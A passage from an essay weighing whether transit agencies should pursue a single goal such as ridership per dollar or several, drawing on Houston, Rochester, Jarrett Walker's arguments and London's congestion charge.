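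One of Yglesias's readers suspected that some managers prefer many goals. If ridership is low, they can point to jobs created or access expanded, and a critic cannot easily show that they have failed. Another reader, who worked on health for the federal government, said that leaders there measured success by whether anyone had yelled at them. In either case, the people who complain most effectively get much of what they want.

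This argument is strong against long lists of goals without priorities or money attached, but weaker against two goals with separate budgets. A playground payment or an oversized station would be hard to justify from either part of Houston's budget. Walker himself warns, on Human Transit, that elected officials who demand both ridership and coverage give their agency contradictory instructions. When a reader there wanted agencies to take responsibility for walking and cycling as well, Walker answered that "all agencies need to focus".

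An agency also can't easily tell in advance which complaints it should resist. The Green Line path and Houston's extra $12 million both followed public pressure. But Houston's board added that money to the budget to pay for bus service in a poor district that was losing it. An agency that had learned to consider only its passenger count might have refused both requests.

Neither Yglesias nor Works in Progress compares agencies with one goal to similar agencies with several. Their examples show that agencies with many goals waste money, but not how much a single goal would save. Yglesias says he cannot promise that California's high-speed railway would have gone well under a mandate to maximise riders per dollar.

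### When one target is enough

A single target works best when it stays close to what people want even after they start pursuing it. The four-hour rule in English emergency departments did fairly well by this standard. Passengers per dollar is probably a good guide to how large a subway station needs to be. It seems a worse guide to which suburbs should keep a bus, given Walker's argument in the dispute over ridership and equity.

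How hard people pursue the target also matters. An agency that tells its planners to put ridership first still leaves them room for judgement. Paying them for each extra passenger would leave less, and an algorithm would use no judgement unless someone had built it in. The formula from Laidlaw and colleagues implies that an agency with a more accurate measure can safely move further from current practice, because the factor √(1 − r²) falls from about 0.87 when the correlation is 0.5 to about 0.31 when it is 0.95.

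Mistakes should also be easy to undo. An agency can restore a cancelled bus route within months, though some passengers may have bought cars by then, but a railway tunnel will stay where it is for a century or more. Ridership may be a better target for railways than for whole bus networks, but a city has far less chance to correct a misjudged railway. A single target is therefore safer for deciding how to build a station than for deciding where the line should go.

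Finally, someone else has to take responsibility for what the target omits. Works in Progress favours charging drivers over buying electric buses as a way to reduce emissions, and reports that London's congestion charge cut greenhouse gases from vehicles by 16%. A transit agency can concentrate on passengers without abandoning the climate if the city actually introduces such a charge.

Under its chief executive, Mark Aesch, the transit authority in Rochester, New York, warned schools, colleges and businesses that it might cut certain routes unless ridership rose or they helped to pay. Income from the resulting agreements came to equal or exceed income from passenger fares, and the authority lowered its fares. Walker admired the firmness but pointed out that cutting low-ridership routes was still a choice about values, which elected officials should make. A college can pay to keep its bus,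 but a few dozen households scattered across a suburb, with no car and no employer to bargain for them, will lose theirs unless the council pays.
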